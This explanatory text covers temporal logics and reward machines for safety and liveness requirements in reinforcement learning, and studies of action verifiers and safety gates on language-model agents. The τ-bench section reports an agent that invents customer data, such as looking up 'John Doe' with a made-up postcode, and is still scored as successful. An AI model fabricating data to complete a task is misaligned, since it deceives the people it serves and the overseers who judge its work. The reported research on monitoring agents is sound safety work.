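**LTL on finite traces**, or LTLf, evaluates the usual formulas on a sequence that ends. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) uses it because its episodes stop at a fixed horizon. F dock means that the robot docks before the end, and G not stairs means that it doesn't fall before the end. X φ is false at the last step because there is no next one, so the rule "after a low-battery warning, the robot turns towards the dock at the next step" fails if the warning comes at the last step. A second operator, weak next, is true at the last step, so the rule holds in this case if it is written with weak next instead of X.

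The change is largest for nested operators. G F dock requires that, at every step, the robot is on the dock then or later. The last step of a finite trace has no later step, so the formula holds exactly when the robot is on the dock at the end. F G dock holds under the same condition, so the difference between returning again and again and staying for good disappears. A robot that docks a hundred times but ends its episode in the hallway violates both formulas.

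Short episodes also make it easy to satisfy a rule trivially. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* points out that "every request is eventually granted" holds in any episode that contains no request. A high success rate on such a rule may only mean that requests were rare.

**Geometric LTL** (GLTL) makes the deadline random. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives each temporal operator a timer that runs out at each step with a fixed probability. If the timer keeps running with probability μ at each step, a robot that docks at step k satisfies "eventually dock" with probability μᵏ. This equals the discounted reward for docking at step k, so the robot again prefers risky short routes.

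In exchange, small errors in the learner's estimates matter less. If a parked robot slips once in a million steps instead of never, its probability of satisfying G not stairs drops from 1 to 0.9999 with a timer at μ = 0.99, but to 0 in ordinary LTL.

GLTL also records whether a violation has already happened, which simple rewards can't do. In an example adapted from Littman and colleagues, a robot has to dock without touching a freshly washed floor. One route crosses that floor for a single step and always reaches the dock. The other goes round it, but with probability p the robot slides onto the washed floor and gets stuck there forever. Only the second route can satisfy the requirement. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for docking and a fixed penalty for each step on the washed floor, with a discount factor of 0.8. Any penalty above 0.16 makes the second route better when p = 0.1, but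 no penalty does when p = 0.3, because a stuck robot incurs the penalty again at every step. Under GLTL, the second route is better for every p below 1.

**Reward machines** are automata that give rewards and provide the memory a learner needs for temporal tasks. *Do It for HER* (2026) explains that classical reinforcement learning can't directly handle rewards that depend on the history. For "visit the kitchen, then the dock", a machine with the states "start", "kitchen visited" and "finished" gives a reward of 1 on the move to "finished". The requirement the learner is effectively trained on depends on when the machine gives rewards and how the learner discounts them. If the only reward comes at the end and is discounted, the learner is trained to finish as soon as possible, although the original requirement was only to finish eventually.

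Such rewards are often too rare to learn from. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) therefore splits the task's automaton into its safety and liveness parts. It first finds the automaton states from which success is no longer possible. The conditions for avoiding these states become constraints, and the remaining conditions for advancing through the automaton become subgoals. When the robot misses a subgoal, the learner relabels the attempt as if the place it reached had been the goal, so failed attempts also produce rewards. For safety, the learner only predicts whether a violation will ever occur, which is easier than predicting a sum of future penalties. The method outperformed reward machines on several simulated control tasks, and its policies also worked on a real robot arm in a cluttered cabinet.

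**Signal temporal logic** (STL) expresses requirements on measured quantities over real time, such as "within 60 seconds, the robot is less than 0.1 m from the dock". Each run gets a robustness score, which measures by how much it satisfies or violates the requirement. For "always stay at least 0.5 m from the stairwell", the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 0.5 m. STL can express liveness properties only if its time intervals may be infinite.

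Researchers often use robustness scores as rewards, but a score that records the smallest distance so far depends on everything that happened before. Adding the recent history to the state solves this only for short horizons. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, instead build a reward machine from an automaton with a clock, and the machine's memory is a list of automaton states and clock readings. A policy that earns the maximum return of 1 satisfies the requirement with probability 1. They avoid maximising the average robustness score because that can favour policies that often violate the requirement. For example, a policy that scores 2 on half its runs and −0.5 on the other half violates the requirement half the time, but its average of 0.75 is higher than that of a policy that always scores 0.3.

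### Temporal rules for transformers

Language models are transformers, neural networks that generate a sequence one item at a time. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained transformers to generate moves in a grid world with bombs and goals. The networks learned from recorded runs, without trying anything themselves. Training minimised

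α · (logic loss) + (1 − α) · (imitation loss),

where the logic loss is the negative logarithm of the estimated probability that a generated run satisfies an LTLf formula. One formula was the safety property G not bomb. The other added the liveness requirement F goal.

The Decision Transformer, one of two network types they tested, behaved the same way under both formulas:

| Weight α of the logic loss | Runs that hit a bomb | Runs that reach a goal |
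|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 100% |

At α = 0.6, the network learned to stay safe but didn't reach the goal, even when the formula included F goal. At α = 0.8, it reached the goal even when the formula didn't include the goal. The liveness part of the formula therefore can't explain the success.

The logic loss made a small difference for the other network type, the Trajectory Transformer. Without it, this network hit bombs in 65% of runs and reached a goal in 1.8%. With the best setting for the safety formula, the network hit bombs in 47% of runs and reached a goal in 2.7%. With F goal included, it reached a goal in 4.7% of runs, but bomb hits stayed at 65%.

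### Tool-using agents with a turn limit

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that look things up or change them. Its episodes usually end after a fixed number of turns, so "eventually finish the task" becomes "finish within 15 turns". Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured what happens to task completion when a verifier checks each action first. They used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline and a shop, and ran 2,970 episodes. The agents had to follow three rules:

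- Don't change any data before verifying the customer's identity.
- Don't make an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit confirmation.
- Don't make up identifiers or other data.

All three are safety properties, since one forbidden action permanently violates them. The liveness part is the task itself, which counts as done if the database is in the right state when the episode ends.

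Sah and colleagues compared an agent without checks with two versions in which the same model also plans and verifies. One verifier had only general guidelines, and the other also had the company's rules. If a verifier rejected an action, the agent could revise it. GPT-OSS-20B had 15 turns per episode and GLM-4-9B had 30. "Safe" in the table means that the agent completed the task without breaking any rule.

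| Model and checks | Airline: completed | Airline: safe | Shop: completed | Shop: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, none | 22.7% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, general | 25.3% | 0.7% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, company rules | 23.3% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, none | 28.7% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, general | 26.0% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, company rules | 25.3% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

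The checks barely changed completion rates and rarely made completion safe, although the verifier caught up to 94% of forbidden proposals. A single missed violation makes an episode unsafe. If the agent proposes ten forbidden actions and the verifier has a 6% chance of missing each one, at least one gets through 46% of the time.

In over 93% of its violations in the shop, GPT-OSS-20B made up data. In one episode without checks, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent got full marks for completing the task despite the violation.

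Sah and colleagues report that in nearly 85% of interventions, the blocked agent failed to find a safe alternative. Episodes with a verifier rejection but no failed tool call still succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes without rejections or errors. Many of these successes were unsafe.

The effect of the checks on task completion depends on the turn limit. With a limit of 5 turns, GPT-OSS-20B would have completed 16.0% of the airline tasks without checks and 9.3% with the company rules. With 10 turns, it would have completed 22.7% and 20.7%, and by the end of the episodes the checked agent is slightly ahead. In a separate test in the shop, however, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased completion only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 had no further effect. Safe completion stayed near zero at every limit. The checks also made the model process 2.0 to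 2.8 times as much text.

Retries don't count as turns, so an agent and its verifier could disagree forever without reaching the turn limit. Sah and colleagues therefore allow three attempts per turn and then carry out the last proposal, even if the verifier has rejected it. This means that the verifier, unlike a shield, can't guarantee that the agent follows the safety rules. That mattered little here, since the agent carried out a rejected proposal in only 28 episodes.

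The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that checks should cover whole plans as well as single actions. It rates the certainty of the underlying finding as very low because nobody has replicated it. Both models are also small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may recover better from a block.

### When the run starts with a violation

Sometimes a safety property has already been violated when the agent takes over. In *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent controls a simulated power grid in which some lines are already overloaded. Since "no line is ever overloaded" has already failed, Zhou and colleagues use a different safety requirement, that the agent must not make the violation worse, and a liveness requirement, that it eventually clears all overloads. They enforce the safety requirement with a gate that tries out each proposed action on a copy of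 the simulator. They don't enforce the liveness requirement, but measure whether the agent meets it in episodes of 8 steps, with up to three proposals per step.

The gate compares the states before and after a single action and uses no temporal formula. The table shows how often the agent cleared all overloads under different gates, first in three selected scenarios and then in all 24 scenarios that a planning program needed several actions to solve.

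| The gate admits an action if | 3 scenarios | 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| it clears all overloads at once | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| the total overload grows by at most 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| no new line becomes overloaded | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| no new line becomes overloaded, and no existing overload grows by more than about 5% | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

Without a gate, the agent succeeded once in 21 episodes. With the strictest gate, it never succeeded, because the gate blocked every first step of a repair that needs several. The gate based on total overload allowed actions that helped at first but left the agent stuck with some overload. It can also allow an action that makes one line much worse, because the total still falls if two overloads change from 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1. The last gate rejects such an action, and the agent then proposes another from the same state.

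Zhou and colleagues prove that under the last gate no additional line ever becomes overloaded if the simulator is accurate. The limit on existing overloads is looser, because eight increases of 5% compound to 48%. They don't prove that the agent ever clears the overloads, which depends on what it proposes.

Tests on energy use in buildings show two ways an agent can fail to recover. Qwen3-8B recovered in 14 of 15 episodes with a limit of 8 steps, and in all 15 with a limit of 16. Gemma-3-12B recovered in only 10 of 15. In one scenario, the gate admitted every action Gemma-3-12B proposed, but the agent stalled before the action that would have completed the recovery.
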